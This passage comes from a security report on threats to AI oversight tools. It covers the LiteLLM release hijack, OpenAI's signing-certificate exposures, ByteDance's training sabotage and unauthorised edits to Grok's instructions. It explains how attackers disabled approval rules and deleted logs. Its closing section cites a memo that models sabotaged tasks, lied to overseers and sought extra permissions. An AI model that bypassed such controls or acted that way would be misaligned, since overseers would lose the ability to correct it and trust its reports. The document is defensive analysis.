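That evening the attacker used the owner's token to run workflows that collected the tokens of two engineers with maintainers' rights. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker deleted the records of these runs within minutes. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows* (Zanki, 2026) reports that the security company Socket also uncovered the workflows, but only after the altered release. LiteLLM seems to have missed the workflows for 11 days, since on the day of the release it still didn't know how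 the tokens had been stolen.

On 21 October the attacker tried to change the release process through an ordinary proposal. This failed because LiteLLM tightly restricted who could approve changes to that repository. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and redirected the process to a different source of code. The Hacker News and Jensen and Wang report when the later events happened.

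| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the restrictions and redirects the release process |
| 11:39 to 11:40 | LiteLLM's pipeline publishes the altered version on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes altered container images |
| 11:53 to 11:54 | The attacker deletes the records of the release runs |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
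| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM becomes aware of the altered release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the altered version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing the altered images |

The altered code came from a repository whose owner's name differed from that of LiteLLM's owner only by an extra hyphen. A busy engineer could easily miss the hyphen, but a program that compares names exactly would catch it. A provenance attestation might have exposed the switch if it had recorded the code's true source and users' software had rejected every source except the genuine repository.

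An outsider raised the alarm 27 minutes after publication, and LiteLLM became aware of the release almost an hour later, before six in the morning in California. The container images stayed up longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to them. Any team that publishes an oversight tool should make sure someone can withdraw a release at any hour, using access that doesn't also allow them to publish one.

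*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users downloaded the altered version about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Wiz considers this typical of criminals who run AI services at other people's expense, as the thieves did with METR's credits. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the release.

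The October attack comes about as close as any on public record to subverting an AI oversight tool through its engineers' accounts. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026) describes malware that stole credentials, including those stored in LiteLLM gateways, and could fetch further code. No published report mentions altered logs or altered model answers. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect customers who ran its private enterprise release.

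### Two accounts are not always two people

Two-person approval should stop anyone from releasing harmful software alone. But the software that enforces the rule checks only that two different accounts took part, not that two people did. Bybit's approvers were present and might have noticed something wrong, whereas no honest person took part in the LiteLLM approval.

The protection the rule gives depends partly on how many people may approve. Suppose each engineer has a 2 percent chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent. If only two particular engineers can make a release together, a thief needs both their credentials. The chance that both are stolen in the same year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

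Now suppose that any two of twenty engineers can approve a release. The chance that nobody loses their credentials is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.668. The chance that exactly one person does is 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 0.272. In all other cases at least two people lose their credentials, so the chance that a thief can make a release is about 1 − 0.668 − 0.272 = 0.06. This is 150 times the risk with the fixed pair, although each engineer is as careful as before, because the thief can use any one of 190 possible pairs.

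| Engineers who may approve | Possible pairs | Chance that at least two lose their credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 190 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 26% |

A fixed pair of approvers is impractical because releases would stop whenever either was ill. Five approvers seem a reasonable compromise for an oversight tool, with about a fifteenth of the risk of having twenty. LiteLLM's case offers some support for short lists, because the repository with tightly restricted approvals blocked the stolen accounts until the attacker switched the restrictions off.

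All these figures assume that stealing one engineer's credentials makes it no easier to steal another's. The chance of losing both is the chance of losing the first multiplied by the chance of then losing the second. If the first token gives access to a system that holds the second, the chance of then losing the second is close to 1 rather than 0.02. The fixed pair then fails with a probability of almost 0.02, about fifty times the original estimate.

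In its first account, written on the day of the attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had to get past "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that some of its early assumptions were wrong. The final account describes a single chain, in which the master key, which nobody had revoked, led to the owner's token, and that token led to the other two.

Engineers at one company usually share other things too, such as a build system, a laptop supplier and the administrator who resets their passwords. A developer that wants two approvals to be independent should therefore check what a thief could reach with each approver's credentials, especially whether the thief could get another approver's credentials. Splitting the approvals between teams helps only if the teams store their credentials separately.

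### A device in the office

Until days before the attack, an authorised engineer started each LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office had to approve it. The company then relaxed this rule and let any two engineers start and approve a release between them, so that it could publish releases and fixes more often. The attacker had been able to read LiteLLM's repositories since 10 October and may have noticed the change, though Jensen and Wang don't suggest this.

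A thief can copy a token remotely, but using a device in an office normally means going there or persuading someone there to help. In the example with twenty engineers, the chance that at least one loses their credentials is about one in three. If the chance that a thief also gets control of the device is one in a thousand, the chance of an unauthorised release is about 0.0003, compared with 0.06 under the relaxed rule. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and it would be far too optimistic for a device that accepts commands over the network.

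The device has to be used for each release, not only at login. PyPI recommends that developers protect their accounts with hardware keys, which make logins harder to phish. But the tokens stolen from LiteLLM, like the session tokens stolen from Safe's developer, worked without a further login check, so a hardware key at login would not have stopped the attacker from using them.

The old rule might not have stopped the attacker either. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove it. Anyone who can change an approval rule alone can, in effect, approve a release alone. In the example, if the owner has the same 2 percent chance of losing a token as everyone else, the risk of an unauthorised release cannot fall below 2 percent, however strict the rule is. The rule change saved the attacker a step, but the attack was probably possible without it.

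Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate tokens for the release to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. That is plausible, but the attacker had just made a conspicuous entry by using the owner's token to switch off a repository's protections, and the release still went out about half an hour later. Such an entry doesn't help while the people who would understand it are asleep. It would be safer if a change that weakens an approval rule took effect only after a day, with several people warned immediately, or if making the change also required the device.

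LiteLLM relaxed the rule because users need fixes quickly and the rule required someone to be near the device. The team behind a monitoring system would feel the same pressure in the week before a model launch, when it may be changing the system several times a day. A second device in another office would allow faster releases without giving up the physical check. If the team still has to make an exception, it can set an end date and have someone outside the team review each release made under the exception.

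### Credentials for coding agents

LiteLLM's AI coding agents needed a credential that let them propose changes. The company gave the agents' platform the owner's unrestricted personal token, which could also approve changes, alter the rules and administer every repository.

A better arrangement would give the agents their own account, which could only propose changes in the repositories they work on. An attacker who broke into the platform could still have proposed harmful code, but a person would have had to accept it. Short-lived tokens alone would probably not have helped, because the master key worked for months and the attacker could have used it to get a new token at any time.

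Separate accounts also keep two-person approval meaningful when agents do much of the work. Suppose an agent uses an engineer's token to propose a change to an alert rule, and a colleague approves it. The log shows two people, but the engineer may never have seen the change. If another agent gave the colleague's approval, neither person may have seen it. An AI developer can avoid this by labelling agents' accounts and never counting them towards the two approvals. This matters most for changes to the tools that monitor the agents.

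The platform was an experiment, and experiments tend to get less protection than finished products. METR's loss of credits also began with a researcher's personal setup for running agents. A reasonable rule is to protect a system according to the most powerful credential it holds, regardless of its official status. By that standard, LiteLLM's experimental platform was one of the company's most sensitive systems.

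The chain of failures began when LiteLLM identified the exposed keys and recorded that they needed revoking, but did not finish the job. Overwriting the public file could not undo the exposure, since anyone might have copied it already. The simplest safeguard is to keep such a task open until someone has tried the old key and confirmed that it fails. The test takes a minute, and if LiteLLM had followed this rule in May, the attacker's key would have been useless in October.

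### Using a shared gateway in an evaluation harness

An evaluator's machines are attractive to this kind of thief because they may hold credentials for models from many companies. Jensen and Wang report that the attacker searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for credentials for AI services. Martin reports that Microsoft found the October malware ran whenever the Python programming language started on an infected machine. An evaluator that had installed it could therefore have lost its credentials during a test that never used LiteLLM.

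Both altered releases were gone within hours, so a short wait before installing new versions would have avoided them. PyPI suggests three days as an example. It also warns that two popular update tools skip the wait by default for security fixes, so evaluators should check how their tools handle this. Many users have no such protection. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March fetched the newest version automatically, and Hnyk found that 88 percent of the packages that depended on LiteLLM had not restricted its version tightly enough to exclude the altered releases.

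Developers of those packages have a fair reason not to require one exact version of LiteLLM, because that may conflict with other packages that need a different one. The evaluator that installs the harness can instead pin the versions in a lock file, which lists every direct and indirect dependency with its fingerprint. PyPI cautions that a list of version numbers without fingerprints is not enough.

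These precautions protect credentials, but the evaluator also needs to know that the gateway passes on questions unchanged. The evaluator can record a sample of requests as they leave the harness and again as they leave the gateway, then compare the two. The formats will differ, so someone has to specify in advance which changes are legitimate. This comparison could have caught the moved instructions in July, before the bill arrived. It would also help to send each model a few questions directly and look into any consistent difference from the answers that come through the gateway.

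Since November, LiteLLM has signed its releases without a stored key, so an intruder has one less secret to steal. This would not stop someone who controls the release process, as the October attacker did. An evaluator that uses LiteLLM therefore has good reason to ask the company who can now change the approval rule and whether one person can still do it alone.

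## OpenAI: compromised employee devices and signing certificates

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI twice ran third-party software packages that attackers had altered. At the end of March, one ran in the workflow that signs the company's Mac applications. In May, another package infected two employees' devices and gave attackers access to source code repositories that held signing certificates. After the first incident, OpenAI chose a setting that would have prevented the second, but had not yet applied it to those two devices.

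### An altered package in the signing workflow

Axios is a free JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. The attackers first targeted its lead maintainer, whose description of the attack Solar Designer copied into a message to the oss-security mailing list (2026). Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, with the company's branding and profiles of its supposed staff. During an online meeting that followed, apparently with several people, the maintainer saw a notice that something on the computer was supposedly out of date. The maintainer thought this was about the meeting software and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer.

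On 31 March the attackers used the maintainer's credentials to publish two altered versions of Axios on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages. Users began reporting the problem within about 40 minutes. Like Trivy's attackers, the attackers deleted the reports, using the maintainer's account. Another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm directly. The altered versions were available for about three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, not to TeamPCP.

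During those three hours, OpenAI's signing workflow downloaded and ran one of the versions. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the certificate for ChatGPT's Mac application and for Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI concluded that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when it ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. The company treated the certificate as stolen anyway.

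OpenAI blames two settings. The workflow referred to an outside component by a movable label, although the Trivy attack had shown the danger of such labels 12 days earlier. It also accepted new packages as soon as they were published.

### What a thief can do with a signing key

Code signing uses a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the application's fingerprint. Anyone can check that signature with the public key, and a certificate from Apple links the public key to the developer's name. When someone opens the application, macOS checks the signature against the application's current fingerprint.

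A thief who had OpenAI's private key could sign any program with it, and a Mac would attribute the program to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) describes this as the main danger of the March incident.

macOS has a second safeguard, called notarization. The developer sends the signed application to Apple, which scans it for malware and records its approval. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new approvals under the old certificate, so macOS would block a fake application unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also reviewed all the earlier approvals and found none that it had not expected.

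Revoking the certificate immediately would have been safer in one respect, but macOS would then also have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine applications. OpenAI gave users until 8 May to update, which was reasonable because the block on new approvals addressed most of the risk in the meantime. Some users did not notice, including one who complained in *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, that Codex had been moved to the bin and that none of ChatGPT's suggested fixes worked. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice.

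The same thing could happen to an oversight tool. Suppose a developer signs the monitoring program that runs on its engineers' laptops and revokes the certificate after a theft. Laptops that still have the old version may block it, which would leave the machines furthest behind on updates unmonitored. The developer should therefore confirm that each laptop has the new version before revoking the certificate, and investigate any laptop that stops reporting.

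Some businesses allow only approved applications on their Macs. OpenAI tells them that its certificate has changed but its team identifier has not, so a business that recognises OpenAI's software by the identifier may not need to do anything. However, a list of approved identifiers would also accept a program that a thief had signed with the old key. A list of exact certificates is stricter but needs updating after every replacement.

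### Two devices in May

On 11 May, three days after the deadline for Mac users, attackers published 84 altered versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to TanStack's advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (OSV, 2026), the malware ran as soon as someone installed one of these versions. It collected credentials from the machine, then tried to spread by altering any packages the victim maintained.

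Two days later, OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) disclosed that the malware had affected two employee devices. The attackers had accessed a limited number of the internal source code repositories available to those employees and had taken "limited credential material". OpenAI says they took no other information or code.

The repositories also held signing certificates, and the notice lists the signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android as affected. It does not specify whether the attackers copied them. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had used the stolen credentials, signed malware as OpenAI, altered its software, or reached user data or production systems.

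OpenAI isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions and replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the malware could wipe a machine when someone revoked a token, so disconnecting a device before revoking its tokens was particularly important in this attack.

OpenAI also hired an outside forensics firm and temporarily restricted code deployment. For an oversight tool, that restriction may be the most useful step. A company that does not know who holds its engineers' credentials cannot be sure who made a change, and a pause keeps an attacker's changes from going live. The pause also delays legitimate fixes, so someone needs to be able to approve urgent ones another way.

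The company then re-signed all its applications, and Mac users had to update again by 12 June. OpenAI was apparently withdrawing the certificate it had introduced in April, since it had already scheduled the older one to go out of use on 8 May. Replacing a key achieves little if attackers can reach the new one just as easily. Companies can keep signing keys in dedicated hardware, which produces signatures without releasing the key. An attacker who controlled an engineer's laptop might still be able to request a signature but could not copy the key, and the hardware could record each request.

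### A setting that had not reached every device

OpenAI reports that after the Axios incident it sped up work to strengthen the protection of credentials in its build systems, set a minimum age for new packages, and add software to check where packages came from. It was introducing these defences in phases, and on 11 May, 41 days after the altered Axios release, the two devices still lacked the configuration that OpenAI says would have prevented the download.

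Six weeks is not very slow for a large company. A setting that blocks new packages can stop engineers' software from building, so it is sensible to try it on a few machines first. But an attacker may need only one unprotected device. Suppose each unprotected device independently has a 1 percent chance of installing an altered package during an attack. If n devices are unprotected, the chance that at least one becomes infected is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

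| Devices with the setting | Devices without it | Chance of at least one infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 200 | 87% |
| 95% | 100 | 63% |
| 99% | 20 | 18% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

At 95 percent coverage, the expected number of infected devices falls from 20 to 1, but the company will probably still have an intruder.

The order in which devices get the setting therefore matters a great deal. If only 40 of the 2,000 devices can open the repositories that hold signing keys, the company can protect the keys from this kind of attack by starting with those 40, even though that is only 2 percent of its devices. At an AI developer, the first group should also include the devices of everyone who can change or release an oversight tool. The developer could suspend other engineers' access to the most sensitive repositories until their devices have the setting.

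A company can also apply the rule in one place. Larsen and colleagues recommend that companies with their own internal copy of the npm library configure it to offer only versions known to be good. A single change then protects every device that downloads from that copy, as long as engineers cannot get blocked versions directly from npm.

### A minimum age for new packages

A minimum package age is a simple setting that makes the program that installs packages refuse any version that has been public for less than a chosen time. The developers of pnpm, one such program, give the example of 1,440 minutes, or one day. They reason that researchers discover most of these attacks quickly and that the altered versions usually disappear within an hour.

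The Axios and TanStack attacks mostly fit that description, though the altered versions lasted longer than an hour. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a one-day wait would have blocked the altered Axios releases. An outside researcher reported the altered TanStack packages about half an hour after the first appeared.

pnpm and a competitor, Yarn, introduced the setting in September 2025, and npm's own installer added it in February 2026, the month before the Axios attack. Some tools now apply a wait by default. pnpm waits one day from version 11, and since July 2026 GitHub's automatic updater, Dependabot, has waited three days before proposing an ordinary update.

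The main drawback of a waiting period is that it also delays good releases. If a library's developers publish a fix on Monday for a flaw that criminals are already exploiting, a company with a three-day wait stays vulnerable until Thursday. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that links out-of-date dependencies to greater security risk.

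Most tools let users make exceptions. codenote.pages.dev's *How pnpm's minimumReleaseAgeExclude Helped with Emergency Security Updates* describes a project that exempted React, a popular JavaScript library, to install an urgent fix. The developers then emptied the list of exceptions and left a comment saying it was for emergencies. Had they left React on the list, the project would have kept accepting every new React release immediately.

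Socket, a security company, says the most disputed part of the design is how to treat emergency fixes. Dependabot proposes security updates without a waiting period. That seems right as a default, but an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can label an altered release an urgent fix. People did recommend the second altered version of xz because of the errors it fixed. Skipping the wait is safer if it depends on a notice from someone other than the package's publisher.

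Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues against dependency cooldowns because age "does not establish integrity" and developers will find ways around a rule that slows everything down. Sonatype sells an alternative, but its first point is true, since a package can be old and malicious. A cooldown only gives other people time to inspect a release. It can still help if everyone waits, because security companies examine new releases as they appear, whether or not anyone has installed them.

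How long to wait before installing a new package version depends on the tool. An evaluation harness that runs in a closed environment can probably use week-old packages without much harm. A monitoring system that accepts connections from the internet may need a fix the same day, and its team should decide in advance who can authorise it.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The altered TanStack packages carried genuine provenance attestations that named the correct repository and release workflow. Anyone who checked them would have rightly concluded that the packages came from TanStack's own release process.

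traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces an account by TanStack's Tanner Linsley of how this happened. An outsider proposed a change to the project, and an automated workflow ran the outsider's code to measure its effects. The code left altered files in a store that the release workflow also used. Nobody approved the proposal, and the outsider withdrew it the same day. About eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated improvement, which started a release. The release workflow loaded the altered files, which took the short-lived token that proves the workflow's identity to npm.

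As at SolarWinds, the tampering happened during the build. The attacker did not steal a maintainer's password or change the release workflow. Short-lived tokens did not help, because the malware used the token within minutes.

SLSA (2026) analyzed what the attestations proved. An attestation records what the build platform observed. It protects well against an impostor who publishes a package under a similar name, because the impostor cannot produce an attestation naming the real project's repository. It does not show that the build did what the project intended, so a user who required the expected repository and workflow would still have accepted the TanStack packages.

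Software that only checked for a valid attestation would probably have let the altered packages through. Of the new defences OpenAI lists, the minimum package age would most clearly have stopped the download.

SLSA puts npm's built-in attestations at Build Level 2, although several reports stated that the attestations met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot plant files that another will use and no build can reach the platform's signing secrets. SLSA concludes that a Level 3 platform would have prevented this attack. It has an interest in defending its own standard, but the conclusion follows from those requirements. SLSA acknowledges that a Level 3 platform would still build malicious source code. It adds that reaching Level 3 on GitHub relies on a shared workflow, so users must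 trust whoever controls it.

A much simpler check, an alert for any package published during a failed release run, might have caught the attack within minutes. The malware broke TanStack's tests, so both release runs failed and skipped their publishing step, yet new packages appeared on npm. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

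SLSA also recommends independent rebuilds, which would not have used TanStack's altered files.

TanStack has since removed the risky type of workflow, stopped using such shared stores and pinned its outside components. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack admitted it had been careless, since GitHub had warned about such workflows for years. GitHub, which owns npm, has restricted what less trusted workflows can write to shared stores. It also lets projects hold each new release until a person approves it with a second login factor. That would have held back the altered TanStack packages, and a maintainer would probably have wondered why 84 new versions had come from failed runs. The feature is optional, however. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that on 28 August attackers published ten altered versions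 of another JavaScript package, all with valid attestations.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

Nothing OpenAI has disclosed shows that either incident affected its monitoring systems or evaluation harnesses, and neither notice mentions such tools. OpenAI has not named the repositories the attackers entered in May or explained what the stolen credentials gave access to, so outsiders cannot tell how close the attackers came to these tools.

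The reassuring findings come from OpenAI itself. In both incidents it hired an outside firm to help investigate, but the notices do not name the firm or describe what it could examine. Grafana Labs, another victim of the TanStack attack, was somewhat more open, naming the security company Mandiant as its independent auditor and saying that Mandiant had access to its logs. Abhishek Sharma, the founder of a consultancy, makes a similar point in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* (2026), writing that OpenAI's May statement matters but "has a boundary".

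The wider attack reached at least one tool related to AI oversight. NewMaxx lists guardrails-ai, a library for checking model outputs, among the packages the malware altered as it spread. The malware's known purpose was to steal credentials, and NewMaxx does not report any change to the library's checks.

OpenAI's statement that it found no altered software may well cover its internal tools. But the specific check it describes in both notices was of its published software, and a system that monitors a company's own agents is not published. After an incident like this, a developer could check its monitoring tools against fresh builds and say publicly that it had done so, without revealing how they work.

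## ByteDance and xAI: unauthorised changes from inside

The attackers who reached OpenAI needed malware to get some of its engineers' access, but an insider has such access from the start. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. In 2025 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, said twice that employees had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Neither company has reported damage to an oversight tool, but insiders at both companies altered how models were trained or how they behaved.

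### What ByteDance confirmed

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 advanced chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance responded on 19 October. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the company confirmed dismissing an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project in its advertising technology team. ByteDance called the reported damage exaggerated and said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models.

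The rumours continued after the denial. Two days later, the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) presented $10 million in damages as fact. In December, Insurance Journal (2024) described the case as an alleged attack on the infrastructure for training a large language model, which ByteDance had said was unaffected.

ByteDance gave its staff more detail in a notice on 5 November. According to *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), the company wrote that the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. In June and July he had written and altered code to attack a research project's training tasks, which wasted resources. The intern was Tian Keyu, who has since discussed the affair publicly.

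ByteDance first left the matter to Tian's university. Company insiders told 凤凰网科技 that ByteDance decided to sue because he kept denying responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that ByteDance wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal noted that such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China.

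The court ordered Tian to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, about 6 percent of what the company sought, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. It is unclear whether Tian also lost his wages. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he had to forfeit all of them on top of the award, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). Tian says the 500,000 yuan was the sum of three years' pay and some of ByteDance's legal costs.

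### Three versions of the interference

On a podcast on 12 October 2026, Tian said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. Tian therefore stopped or stalled the other intern's programs. He now calls his actions wrong and immature, but denies that he wanted the resources for himself.

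A document by former colleagues then began to circulate, and three of them signed it. 凤凰网科技 checked their public profiles and found that two were joint first authors on one of the projects concerned. They were therefore in a position to know what had happened, although they also have a grievance.

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasted | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | About four months |
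| What it affected | A research project's training tasks | One intern's programs | LlamaGen, a small research project, then Goku, a much larger video project |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code | Used a program, written with GPT, to stop or stall tasks | Altered code used in training |

In all three versions, Tian interfered with someone's work without permission, but the scale is still in dispute. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by the Chinese business publication 字母榜, compares the accounts and finds that many doubts remain. When the podcast's host asked Tian whether he had done much the same as the intern he was punishing, he replied that the other intern had administrator rights and so acted more openly. If that is right, at least two interns on the team could stop their colleagues' work.

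The former colleagues also describe how they found the changes. From May to July, Goku's training kept failing in ways they could not reliably reproduce. When only a few of many machines malfunction, the cause may be faulty hardware, bad data, a wrong setting or a mistake in the code. The team spent weeks checking for these. On 30 July someone happened to notice altered code on one machine, in the standard software that supplied data to the model. The login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day, colleagues found more suspicious code in Tian's own folder.

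If this account is accurate, the team spent almost three months debugging, then found a suspect within about a day using login records. It had no particular reason to check them earlier, because most training failures are accidents. But the check takes little effort, and an evaluator whose harness keeps failing on the same few machines could do it in the first week. The evaluator could also compare the installed software's fingerprint with that of a clean copy, since a source review would have missed this change, as it would have missed the one at SolarWinds.

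The document adds that Tian took part in the meetings about the failures. If so, his position was much like Jia Tan's at xz, where the person who caused the errors also helped to explain them. Someone who doesn't work on the affected system should therefore see the login records too.

According to 凤凰网科技's report, Tian's former colleagues also say he gave his team a model to try out as the product of his own project, when it was really PixArt, which anyone could download. This is the report's most serious allegation for anyone who tests models. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to it when the report was published. Whether or not it is true, testers can rule out such a substitution if someone other than the model's developer checks the fingerprint of its weights before the test begins.

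### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company puts before every conversation. Users normally don't see it. It is written in ordinary language, so adding one sentence may be enough to change the chatbot's behaviour.

In February 2025 users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, another xAI founder, wrote on X that an employee had added this without asking anyone because they thought it would help. xAI removed it after users complained. Babuschkin also said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture. That may be true, but culture is a poor safeguard when one new employee can change what a chatbot tells every user.

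On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to X posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had changed Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company said that the change broke its policies and that the person had bypassed its review process for instructions, but it did not name them.

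In February and again in May, the public saw the effects of the changes, but only xAI could say who had made the changes and whether they were authorised. A company has an obvious reason to call an embarrassing change unauthorised. xAI could have published the relevant part of its audit log with names removed, but it did not.

xAI made three promises in May. It would publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed. It kept the first promise within days. Outsiders cannot inspect the other two directly, but they got some evidence in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. If the round-the-clock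 team existed by then, it was not able to stop Grok quickly.

xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. Even if the new checks on employees were working perfectly, they would not have prevented it, because a review stops only the changes that the reviewers recognise as harmful.

### Reviewing settings as well as code

Many companies require a second person to approve new code but let one person change the settings that control it. These settings include a chatbot's instructions, the threshold at which a monitoring system raises an alert, a grading model's scoring instructions, and METR's fast switches in Hawk. Companies treat settings more leniently because staff change them often and a wrong setting is usually easy to undo.

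A small edit to a setting can change a result as much as new code would. Suppose an evaluator tells a grading model to count an answer as dangerous if it contains "any step that would help" someone cause harm. An engineer thinks this catches too many harmless answers and changes the phrase to "complete instructions". The number of answers counted as dangerous falls from 40 in 500 to 12, though neither the model under test nor the harness's code has changed. The engineer may have a good case for the new wording, but anyone who compares the two results without knowing about the edit will conclude that the model has become safer.

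Babuschkin said the employee in February did not have to ask anyone. By May xAI had a review process, but someone bypassed it. A rule that staff are only trusted to follow gives little protection against someone who has decided to break it. To enforce the rule, the running service can load its settings only from a store that accepts only approved changes, and refuse any text whose fingerprint does not match the approved version. Then no employee needs direct edit access to the live settings. It must also be at least as hard for one person to change the approval rule alone as to change the settings alone, as LiteLLM found.

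Requiring a second person's approval slows down urgent corrections. If a chatbot starts praising Hitler at night, an engineer should not have to wait for a colleague to wake up before stopping it. The company could still let one person restore an earlier approved version or switch the chatbot off, since neither action introduces new text. This exception is riskier for a monitoring system, because an earlier version may lack a recently added alert. A second person should therefore review the rollback soon afterwards.

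Instructions are also harder to review than code, because nobody can tell from reading a sentence exactly how a model will respond to it. It makes sense to run a fixed set of questions before and after each change and show the reviewer the answers that differ. The evaluator in the example could have graded the same 500 answers under both wordings, then published the wording with the result.

### What published instructions reveal

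Publishing the instructions lets outsiders read each change instead of guessing at it from the chatbot's behaviour. If an edit affects 2 percent of answers, someone who asks 100 varied questions has an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one affected answer. If it affects one answer in a thousand, the chance is under 10 percent. The change to Grok in May was easy to notice because it appeared under posts about baseball. An edit that altered only the answers to a few questions about one company might have lasted for months, but a reader of the published instructions could have spotted it the same day.

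In the July incident, reporters found a recently added line in Grok's public instructions telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and they could see xAI delete it. But xAI attributed the incident to the code around the model, so the line was at most part of the cause.

The text on GitHub is also only a copy, and an employee who bypasses review has no reason to update it, so the change made in May would probably not have appeared there. Publication would still have helped, because outsiders who saw the chatbot keep raising a subject its published instructions didn't mention would have had reason to ask what else had changed. Having the service itself publish the text it has loaded would be more reliable, but it wouldn't reveal changes to the model's training or to the filters that check its answers.

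A company has better reasons to keep a monitoring system's settings private, since they show what the system overlooks. It can instead publish a fingerprint of the current settings and the date of each change, and let an outside auditor read the settings themselves. Outsiders would then know when the settings changed, and the auditor could find out what was different.

### Whether AI agents are insiders

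Tian says he had an AI model write the program he used. AI developers now also let agents change their code directly, using either the agents' own credentials or, as at LiteLLM, a person's. The usual definition of an insider, anyone with authorised access, was written for people, but it fits such agents rather well.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that governments should treat AI models in sensitive roles as insiders, because models have authorised access and can cause harm with it, on purpose or not. Their access now includes classified US military networks, and in research settings models have sabotaged tasks, lied to their overseers and sought extra permissions. Existing insider-threat programmes mostly refer to a "person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

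The memorandum recommends testing each model under the conditions in which it will work, monitoring it continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will make it lose access. Apollo tests models for this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in the advice being followed, but the access that agents have justifies the advice regardless of who gives it.

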